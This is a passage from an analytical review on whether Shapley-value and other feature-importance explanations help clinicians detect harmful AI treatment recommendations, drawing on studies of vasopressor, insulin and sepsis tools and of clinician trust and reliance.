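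A policy can also respond to the right measurement, in the right direction, but give a dangerous dose. Consider an example in which half of all patients have low blood pressure. Policy C gives these patients a vasopressor dose of 0.2 and gives none to patients with normal pressure. Policy D gives every patient 0.5 more than Policy C does.

| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Dose for normal blood pressure | 0 | 0.5 |
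| Dose for low blood pressure | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average dose | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value of low blood pressure | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Policy D puts every patient in the AI Clinician's highest dose level (above 0.45), including patients who need no drug. Shapley values explain only how far a dose is from the policy's average dose, and policy D's average is too high by the same amount as its doses. If the chart leaves out the average, the two policies look the same. A policy that multiplied every dose by five would have larger Shapley values, but a chart that scales its longest bar to fit the screen would hide the difference.

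A doctor would catch policy D's error from the dose shown next to the chart, because 0.5 is far too much for a patient with normal pressure. Smaller errors are harder to catch. If a patient needs 0.12 and the policy recommends 0.2, the dose is within the usual range and the chart shows a good reason for treatment, so neither reveals that the dose is too high.

### The gap the clinician has to fill

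In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a general argument against relying on explanations of individual decisions. An explanation shows what the model used, and the clinician must judge whether the model used it well. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help users understand a model in general, but users often cannot tell whether the explanation of one case is sensible and rely on unjustified intuition instead.

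*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023) gives the example of a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders. A heatmap of a medical image highlights fat build-up in the liver. The clinician recognises fatty liver as a known condition and may assume that the model has detected it, although the model may be responding to some other property of the same pixels. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) calls this problem an "interpretability gap" and raises the same concern about LIME and Shapley values.

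Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mostly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, while features in a patient's record have clear meanings. They argue that a chart highlighting body mass index and glucose may be enough for a clinician to consider whether the output is sensible. A clinician may also reject a prediction because the explanation shows that the model gave little or no weight to a laboratory result the clinician finds worrying. They add that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that science should abandon significance tests. They propose to remedy misread explanations with better training and with techniques that reduce bias in the explanations themselves.

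Their reply is partly right. A doctor who sees "lactate" on a chart knows which measurement it refers to, whereas a heatmap doesn't provide that information. But a recommended treatment also has to be the right response to the measurement. In the kidney example, the records were clearly labeled, and even a doctor well trained in Shapley values would have seen a sensible reason for the wrong dose. The example of the dismissed laboratory result is more convincing, because the doctor has independent knowledge that conflicts with the chart.

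In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus, nor any trend towards one. They themselves point out that an incorrect output can come with an explanation that seems rational. They suggest that clinicians can instead examine how developers built and tested a tool, and compare the patient with the people in its training data. For the woman recovering from bypass surgery, that comparison would have been more informative than a feature chart, because it would have shown that only six similar patients had received the recommended treatment.

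### Errors that an explanation can expose

The second premise is most plausible when a model relies on something plainly irrelevant. In one demonstration of LIME, the explanations showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background. Anyone who sees the snow highlighted can understand the mistake without knowing how the classifier works. Medical models make similar mistakes. One model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, and a doctor who saw "scanner type" at the top of a feature-importance chart would have good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

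Some evidence suggests that people do react to such information. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues studied displays such as SHAP and LIME for biased models, and found that better understanding of the displays was associated with lower trust in the models. Lower trust is the right reaction to a biased model, but the correlation does not show that better understanding caused the lower trust.

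Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case in which nobody has told users what to look for. They deliberately trained faulty models. For example, they trained a neural network to sort X-rays of children's hands by bone age, after adding a hospital's tag to every training image from before puberty. They also used stripes and blurred backgrounds as false cues, and ran other tasks with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other categories switched its answer to the category linked to that cue more than 85% of the time.

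When the tag was in the image, heatmaps from faulty models usually highlighted it, but they did not reliably reveal the blurred background. A highlighted tag was weak evidence of a fault, because heatmaps also often highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it. Heatmaps from normal models scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

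Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps do not reveal the problem to a user who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without one. Their numbers are less decisive. For three of the four heatmap methods, maps from faulty and normal models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale. The maps differed, but they could not highlight the tag because it was not in the images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure whether explanations can be used to detect unknown cues, and concluded that some may be effective.

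What people do with the explanations matters more for safety. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants about possible false cues. The median ratings for faulty models were:

| Information shown | Not warned | Warned |
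|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but unwarned participants only became undecided. A doctor who is undecided about a dose still has to give or withhold it. Only one group's median fell below the midpoint. That group had been warned and saw how strongly named concepts, such as the false cue, affected the prediction. The participants were judging dog photographs, so the study can only suggest how clinicians would react to a treatment chart. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, similarly reports that people do not always recognise when a model has relied on forbidden features such as image captions.

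A recent follow-up casts doubt on some of the successes too. In one famous case, a heatmap revealed that a classifier was recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such heatmaps appear because the model uses the watermark or because watermarks are conspicuous. They trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs in three versions:

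- The watermark was on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, so it helped to identify dogs.
- The watermark was on half of each, so it was uninformative.
- There was no watermark.

The first group of models used the watermark. On a standard accuracy scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. But all five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, regardless of which images the model had trained on. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance. Its importance was highest for models trained without any watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that other apparent successes need to be re-examined.

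This failure of faithfulness concerns heatmaps. Feature-importance charts for patient records name each feature, so even a doctor who had received no warning would notice "scanner type" or "bed number". Clinicians may rarely encounter a treatment policy that relies on such features, though, because developers usually choose inputs for their medical relevance and can check global charts for irrelevant features before any clinician uses the system. Cinà and colleagues count this check among the benefits of explanations, because it lets developers discard implausible models before a trial.

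A false cue is more likely to pass those checks if it is part of a feature that looks relevant. Suppose doctors order a lactate test mainly when a patient worries them, and the policy has learned to respond to whether a result exists, regardless of its value. The chart would list lactate first. A doctor would think the policy was responding to poor circulation, even if the result was normal.

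## Explanations that match what clinicians expect

Clinicians prefer plausible explanations, meaning ones that look medically sensible whether or not they are faithful, so developers have a reason to produce them. But making every explanation look sensible removes the signs that could alert a clinician to harmful advice.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who knew enough about how the model worked to do so would not need the explanation.

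The table shows how the two properties can combine. In all four cases, the policy recommends too little fluid and the patient is harmed.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The policy relied on kidney function, and the chart shows kidney function | The policy relied on the bed number, and the chart shows kidney function |
| Implausible | The policy relied on the bed number, and the chart shows the bed number | The policy relied on kidney function, and the chart shows the bed number |

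A doctor would probably question a dose based on the bed number but accept one based on kidney function, so a harmful recommendation is most dangerous when its explanation is plausible. The danger is greater still if the explanation is also unfaithful. If the policy used the bed number, a faithful chart would have shown it and given the doctor a reason to question the dose. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario", and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it.

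*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), calls plausible explanations of wrong decisions "misleading explanations". An implausible explanation of a sound recommendation can also do harm if it leads a doctor to reject a good dose.

### Medical rules in an insulin explanation

He and colleagues studied a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and deliberately made its explanations more plausible. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and too little leaves it high. The network came from the group's earlier work on reinforcement learning. Their new study used records of 1,275 patients at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai and 292 at two other hospitals.

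He and colleagues first tried SHAP and integrated gradients. Both ranked past insulin doses highly, and for some types of insulin injection they gave blood glucose little importance. The researchers concluded that the explanation methods needed improvement. But the network may really have relied on past doses, as Gross found for a sepsis policy. The researchers also computed permutation importance for the network, and it too pointed to past doses.

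They then switched to the Shapley Taylor interaction index, which gives importance values to pairs of features as well as to single ones. To estimate these values, software replaces some of the patient's measurements, runs the network on each altered record, and fits a weighted sum of features and pairs to the resulting doses. The coefficients of that sum, α, are the explanation. The software chooses them to minimise:

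(misfit between α and the network's doses) + λ₁ × (violation of rule 1) + λ₂ × (violation of rule 2) + …

Three specialists reviewed the explanations and objected to those that conflicted with guidelines. Engineers turned these objections into five kinds of rule. One discourages explanations in which rising glucose lowers the insulin dose, and another limits the influence of missing records. Each rule has a λ that sets how strongly the software enforces it.

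The formula adjusts only α and leaves the dosing network unchanged, so each patient's recommended dose stays the same, but the reasons shown on the screen change.

In one patient's case, doctors had cut the lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the glucose reading after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. A doctor would expect this combination to raise the next dose. The original explanation showed it lowering the dose, and the version with rules showed it raising the dose. He and colleagues call the original explanation wrong, which it was if the network had in fact responded by raising the dose. But if the network had lowered the dose, the original explanation had exposed a dangerous error, which the rule then hid. The researchers could have settled the question by rerunning the network with different glucose readings, but they judged the explanation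 against medical knowledge instead.

An invented example shows how a rule can hide an error. Suppose a network lowers the dose by 2 units when glucose rises, so the best-fitting coefficient is −2. A rule adds a penalty of λ × α² whenever α is negative. The software now minimises (α + 2)² + λα², which gives:

α = −2 ÷ (1 + λ)

If λ is 9, the coefficient becomes −0.2. The network still subtracts 2 units of insulin, but the explanation shows only a tenth of that. The hospital's screen lists only the ten most important items, so this one might be left off.

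The rule about missing records could also hide that a policy is responding to whether doctors ordered a test, as in the earlier lactate example. A high importance score for a missing record may be the only visible sign of that error.

The rules may reduce accuracy less than this suggests. When the software has only a limited sample of altered records, many sets of coefficients fit the network's doses almost equally well, so a rule that picks the most sensible set reduces accuracy only slightly. The researchers would need to report how much worse the fit became to show whether the rules did only that, but their evaluations measured agreement with medical knowledge.

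For one of these evaluations, three endocrinologists rated explanations for 40 cases without knowing which version they were seeing:

| Share of explanation items that experts accepted | Original | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Feature is relevant | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| Feature and direction are right | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| Feature, direction and size are right | 52.5% | 74.3% |

He and colleagues call the last row "absolute correctness", but it measures plausibility, or how far experts agreed with the explanation. In about a quarter of the items in the original column, the experts accepted the feature but thought it pushed the dose the wrong way. This may be a warning, because a reversed sign is one of the few policy errors that a local chart can reveal. With the rules, that share fell to about 15%, but nobody established how many of the original items had correctly reflected a fault in the network.

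### Eight clinicians and 40 cases

He and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped clinicians choose doses. Four junior and four senior clinicians, none with more than about seven years' experience, chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the network's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and the explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with doses set by three specialists.

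| | No help | Recommended dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean dose error (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Mean confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate with the recommended dose and explanation than with no help. Adding the explanation to the dose reduced the error from 1.01 to 0.89, but this improvement was not statistically significant, and neither was the improvement from the dose alone. He and colleagues suggest that doctors may be unwilling to use a "black box" and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. Their results do not support this, since the dose and the explanation each reduced the error by almost the same amount.

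The three rounds came in a fixed order, so clinicians had already judged each case twice before they saw an explanation for it. The researchers left at least a week between rounds and did not tell the clinicians that the cases were repeats, but practice could still account for some of the improvement. With only eight clinicians, one or two can also shift the averages considerably.

Most of the improvement in accuracy was among junior doctors. For senior doctors, the explanation improved accuracy only modestly but raised confidence significantly. A doctor who is more confident without being much more accurate may be less inclined to question the next recommendation.

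The study does not report how often clinicians accepted a harmful dose, so it cannot give the review's probability of failure on demand. The average error could have fallen because clinicians moved closer to sound recommendations, even if they also moved closer to harmful ones.

In a further test with ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but shuffled the explanation, matching features with the wrong contributions. Experts checked that none of the resulting pairings made medical sense, and the clinicians did not know about the change. The explanation's benefit, measured by a score that combined accuracy with confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, with junior clinicians affected most.

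He and colleagues take this as a reason to build medical knowledge into explanations. The finding also shows that clinicians respond to whether an explanation looks sensible, even when the recommended dose is the same. If a nonsensical explanation can make them less willing to accept a dose, a sensible one may make them more willing, even when the dose is harmful. The study did not test this because it did not pair harmful doses with plausible explanations.

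Zhongshan Hospital has used the system since December 2022. Doctors there see the recommended dose first and can click to expand the explanation.

### When explanations conflict

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, usually because they define importance differently. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care how they would respond to such disagreement. The clinicians looked at a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition triggers an alarm. For each of two patients, the prototype used two explanation methods and listed each method's top three factors.

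For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later set off the alarm highest, and the other left it out. For the second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians mostly did not mind these conflicts as long as the prediction was accurate. One senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion, and a senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor.

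When clinicians did prefer one explanation, they often judged it by how well it matched their own view. A senior neonatal doctor liked one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Another senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink their own judgement. Rethinking is useful when the system is right and the doctor is wrong, but dangerous when a harmful recommendation comes with a plausible explanation.

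Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians only correct predictions, so their interviews don't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of bad advice. Ignoring the conflict is also less risky when the system only gives a warning, because somebody will then examine the patient whatever the explanation, whereas a recommended dose can be prescribed directly. One of the doctors trusted such a tool to list patients who need attention but not to choose drugs or doses.

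Clinicians may not look at explanations when they agree with the system. An HIV clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would open the explanation only if the prediction differed from their own impression. A doctor with this habit who wrongly agreed with a harmful dose would not see the explanation, even if it was faithful and obviously strange.

### Agreement as a reason for trust

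Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a system that predicts when heart failure will suddenly worsen. The participants compared three explanations of one prediction:

- a SHAP bar chart
- counterfactuals, which show how changed laboratory values would change the predicted risk
- an anchor, which is a simple rule that leads to the prediction

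Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mainly because they could read it quickly. Ten also said it fit their clinical experience. One cardiologist expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and said the chart "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Eleven thought SHAP helped them trust the predictions or know when to trust them.

An explanation that matches a clinician's experience is weak evidence that a particular prediction is right. NT-proBNP would be a sensible top feature for almost any patient with heart failure, including one whose risk the model had badly misjudged. Two experienced cardiologists had also checked the case and its explanations for plausibility before the interviews, so the participants were unlikely to see an implausible explanation.

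Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) did include wrong advice in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*. They asked 23 health professionals whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. A computer tool gave a recommendation for each patient, and for the last five it added an explanation that included a SHAP chart. The tool based its recommendations only on the severity of COVID-19, so it wrongly advised discharge for two patients with complications of cancer treatment.

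Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the tool's wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. The two cases involved different patients, so the numbers do not show whether the explanation helped. But even with the explanation and the chart, almost half of the participants sent home a patient who needed admission. The participants found no feature in the model that did not belong, and the list of sensible features did not show that the tool ignored cancer emergencies.

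Participants who agreed with the tool also decided faster when they had an explanation, taking a median of 38 seconds instead of 48. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias, in which people notice the features that support their view and overlook the rest. Practice could also explain the faster decisions, since the cases with explanations always came last.

### Choosing an explainer by how sensible it looks

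Developers can make explanations more plausible without writing medical rules by trying several methods and keeping the one with the most sensible output. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* reports that the AI Clinician Explorer's designers favoured Shapley values with XGBoost for this reason.

Plausibility is a common criterion for choosing and evaluating explanation methods. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, 8 of 25 machine learning practitioners in one study chose an explanation method by its plausibility. A review of papers that proposed new methods found that 68 of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than any other criterion.

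An invented comparison shows the danger. A policy makes 900 sound and 100 harmful recommendations, and a developer tests two explainers on them:

| | Explainer X | Explainer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible charts for sound recommendations (of 900) | 810 | 855 |
| Sensible charts for harmful recommendations (of 100) | 30 | 90 |
| Sensible charts overall | 84% | 94.5% |
| Strange charts that accompany harmful advice | 70 of 160 (44%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |

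A developer who wanted sensible charts would choose Y. But Y produces a strange chart for only 10 of the 100 harmful recommendations, compared with 70 for X. X also produces strange charts for twice as many sound recommendations as Y does, so doctors would sometimes hesitate over a good dose.

The critics of plausibility therefore recommend choosing explanations that are more plausible when the model's decisions are better. Such explanations would not have to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users make better decisions, although it would reveal nothing about how the system works. To build anything similar for treatment, developers would need to know which recommendations were harmful, and they could then simply warn clinicians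 about those.

### The case for plausibility

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that explanations must be plausible. An explanation has to be intelligible to be useful, and people make sense of new information by relating it to what they already believe, so they may not understand an implausible explanation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues instead that people can understand explanations they find implausible. For example, any doctor would understand the explanation "The bed number raised the dose" and find it absurd.

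Clinicians need explanations in terms they understand. In the study by Haas and colleagues, seven participants were confused at some point by the SHAP chart, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Others wanted to see normal ranges next to the measurements. Developers can add labels, familiar units and reference ranges without changing any importance values. Problems arise when they also change which features appear, or whether those features raise or lower the dose.

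Plausibility also matters because clinicians can judge it. They cannot inspect a neural network, so an implausible explanation may be their only warning of a fault. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information printed in the background of a scan. A faithful explanation would highlight that text, exposing the fault but scoring badly for plausibility. The framework recommends measuring faithfulness and plausibility separately.

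The German interviews suggest that clinicians can do this kind of checking. One cardiologist objected to a counterfactual with an unrealistic sodium level, and warned that another might lead someone to give a blood transfusion just to raise the patient's hemoglobin. The cardiologist could raise both objections because nobody had filtered those values out.

Checking an explanation for plausibility works only if the explanation is faithful. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* similarly treats faithfulness as crucial in biomedical decisions and plausibility as important but "not indispensable". The medical rules from He and colleagues could support such checks if the software left the explanation unchanged and marked every item that broke a rule. The doctor would then see that rising glucose had apparently lowered the insulin dose, and could find out why before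 prescribing it.

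## Understanding, trust and reliance

Feature-importance charts can help clinicians catch harmful advice only if clinicians read and understand them, which is the third premise of the argument. In tests, clinicians usually read these charts correctly, but there is less evidence that they know how to use them. Researchers have more often studied whether explanations make clinicians trust the system.

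### What researchers measure

| | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowing what the explanation means | Test questions or self-ratings |
| Trust | Attitude to the system | Questionnaires |
| Reliance | What the clinician does with the advice | Decisions made with and without it |
| Appropriate reliance | Following sound advice and rejecting harmful advice | Decisions counted separately for sound and harmful advice |

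Trust is only a rough guide to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their questionnaire answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Reported reliance was higher among people who used the explanations more and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that someone can distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

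Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance, because a doctor might have chosen the same treatment anyway. Researchers therefore often ask people to decide, show them the advice and let them decide again. For a dose, they can then calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor first chooses a vasopressor dose of 0.10 micrograms per kg per minute, the policy recommends 0.30, and the doctor settles on 0.20. The weight of advice is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor had kept the original dose and 1 if the doctor had adopted the policy's. The formula does not measure which dose was better. The doctor raised the dose too little if the patient needed 0.30, and should not have raised it at all if the patient needed 0.10.

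Raees and Papangelis adopt an earlier definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". They found 22 studies that measured it with objective data. Seven reported that changes such as adding explanations improved appropriate reliance, five reported that they worsened it, and six reported no clear effect. Most participants were novices at the task, so the results may not apply to clinicians.

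A score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people catch no more of the harmful advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice when they saw explanations and 40.0% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall score rose because people followed more of the correct advice. Explanation A in the earlier invented example would also have raised this score, although it led clinicians to accept more harmful recommendations.

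### Reading a chart and acting on it

Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested whether clinicians could read Shapley values for a sepsis test. Fifteen nurses and 15 other clinicians each completed eight assessments based on real patients. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%), and all 30 preferred the screen that showed the values. The software used interventional Shapley values, which break the correlation between features. This version suits a doctor who is checking a recommendation.

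This is strong evidence that clinicians can read such a chart. It is weaker evidence that the chart improves their understanding of the system, because the researchers relied on self-ratings to measure understanding. In all 240 assessments, including the five where they misread the values, clinicians said the values had helped them understand how the algorithm reached its result. Watson and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone made a different decision.

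Other clinicians have found the charts harder to understand. Some of the German professionals interviewed by Haas and colleagues needed a brief explanation of the SHAP chart's labels and units. The 23 professionals studied by Wysocki and colleagues did not report significantly better understanding, trust or satisfaction when the tool's advice came with an explanation.

A clinician who can read a chart explaining a treatment recommendation must still decide what to do next. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed a prototype to four doctors and four nurses from intensive care. The planned software will recommend ventilator settings, such as how much air to deliver with each breath. The doctors as a group and the nurses as a group correctly described the feature-importance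 chart, picked out the measurement with an importance of 80%, and found where to click for more measurements.

Yet the doctors questioned how anyone would interpret the chart or act on it in practice. One wrote: "Importance is not clear. Which consequences should be drawn?" The nurses mostly found the chart easy to understand but doubted they would use it in daily work. The doctors also suggested removing the numbers from the axis, because only the relative lengths of the bars seemed to matter. That would make the chart quicker to read but hide how large each contribution is.

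The doctors reacted differently to a second kind of explanation, a simple if-then rule that approximates how the software reached its recommendation. Three of the four found the rule easy to understand, and the fourth gave no rating. All four considered it unsuitable for clinical work because it made the system look simpler than it was and might teach inexperienced staff rules that nobody had validated. One called it "false security". These doctors had helped develop the system, and colleagues who had not might have missed the problem.

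Clinicians may also skip explanations they could understand. Mohammad Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 doctors and pharmacists who work in cancer care. Some skipped explanations because they weren't interested, didn't want to delay the decision, or found the explanation redundant or too complex. Others read explanations mainly to confirm what they already thought. Rahman and colleagues concluded from their interviews in Australian intensive care that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and matter less as clinicians learn from experience how useful it is. If so, a study of first-time users will overestimate how often clinicians read the chart after a year of daily use.

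Presentation affects how well people think they understand. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one feature at a time. Members of the public and medical students reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers took format into account, only Occlusion-1 as text did better than SHAP as a chart, which suggests people were responding mainly to the text. A developer could therefore raise self-rated understanding by rewriting a chart in words, without giving clinicians any new information about the policy.

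### Why higher trust is not evidence of safety

Three reviews have counted how explanations affect clinicians' trust:

| Review | Trust rose | No clear effect | Mixed | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues (10 studies) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Jackson and colleagues (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (33 assessments) | 24 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

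In the oldest, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies. Some of the five favourable results also came from studies that provided only weak evidence. One was a survey of 86 radiographers' perceptions of AI, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how the researchers measured trust.

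*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* gives the most favourable count, but covers only imaging. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) give the least favourable count in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which includes only studies with at least 30 clinicians.

A fall in trust can be desirable when the advice is wrong. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations lowered trust when they accompanied incorrect advice, as the safety argument predicts. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. A researcher who recorded only trust would have wrongly ranked the second group of results above the first.

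Trust is usually an attitude to a system as a whole, so it may not help a doctor spot a single harmful recommendation. If a doctor knows that a policy gives sound advice to nine patients in ten, the doctor's trust should be high, but it will be just as high for the tenth patient. To protect that patient, the doctor needs a reason to doubt that particular recommendation. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues found that trust was roughly appropriate for clinicians as a group, because experienced clinicians, who have less to gain from advice, tended to trust it less, but that individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

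Developers have good reason to care about trust, because clinicians may ignore even sound advice from a system they distrust. But it does not follow that clinicians who trust a policy catch more of its mistakes.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 measured whether trust matched the quality of the advice. Strong and colleagues warn against treating higher reported trust as evidence of appropriate reliance.

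### A trial of SHAP and clinical explanations

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) measured both trust and reliance. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products for patients before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. The researchers balanced the order of the three versions so that practice would not favour one of them.

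| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all clinicians | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Weight of advice, surgical departments | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Trust, all clinicians | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Trust, surgical departments | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100), all clinicians | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Clinicians moved furthest towards the advice when it came with a clinical interpretation, and this version also scored highest for trust and usability. Across all participants, those who trusted the system more tended to accept more of its advice. In the surgical departments, however, the weight of advice did not change significantly, although trust rose about as much as elsewhere. A researcher who had measured only trust would have expected a clear change, but this subgroup was small, so the trial may have missed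 a real one.

The trial's abstract and results tables do not mention any wrong advice or compare responses to right and wrong recommendations. The results therefore show that explanations made clinicians more willing to move towards the system's answer, but they cannot show that patients were safer. If all the advice was sound, a higher weight of advice was an improvement. However, the same persuasive text might have moved clinicians just as far towards a harmful recommendation.

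The findings for senior clinicians make this question more pressing. When shown only the result, faculty members had an average weight of advice of 0.34, compared with 0.51 for residents (doctors in training). When shown the clinical interpretation, both groups averaged 0.73. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts were less likely than other clinicians to follow incorrect advice. If the faculty members' initial reluctance included some of this useful scepticism, the explanation may have removed it.

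### Intensive care clinicians and the AI Clinician

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* is closer to the treatment policies discussed here because its participants received real recommendations from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The participants were 24 intensive care clinicians: 15 senior doctors, 3 doctors in specialist training and 6 advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. Each thought aloud while deciding whether to raise, lower or keep the current fluid and vasopressor doses for four patients.

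The first patient came without a recommendation, and the second came with one in words. The third patient's recommendation also had a SHAP chart, and the fourth's had a bar chart of five alternative treatments. Everyone saw these formats in the same order, but the researchers randomised which patient appeared at each stage. They chose cases in which the policy disagreed with what most doctors had done.

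On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than in words alone, and 1.08 points higher for how much it helped their confidence. But their decisions hardly changed. They chose the same treatment as the policy about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. The insulin study similarly found that explanations raised senior doctors' confidence much more clearly than their accuracy.

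From the recordings, the researchers identified four ways of using the advice. The table gives the number of decisions that fell into each category:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Not influenced | Partly accepted | Fully accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Clinicians who ignored the advice had usually chosen a treatment before they considered the advice. The three clinicians in the "consider" group either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it. They followed it mainly when they felt unsure, but an unsure clinician is poorly placed to notice that the advice is wrong. Half of the participants negotiated, taking one part of a recommendation and changing or postponing the rest.

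The recordings also show that agreement overstates reliance. Clinicians' choices agreed with the policy in 42% of cases, but clinicians changed their decision to match it completely in 12 of 72 (17%).

The SHAP chart influenced some decisions, though not always for a good reason. One clinician rejected the policy's advice because they could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, would lead it to recommend fluid instead of a vasopressor. But the clinician had mistaken the chart for an explanation of the treatment, when it explained only the patient's state. Another clinician had expected the policy to rely on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, and spent extra effort trying to guess where the recommendation came from.

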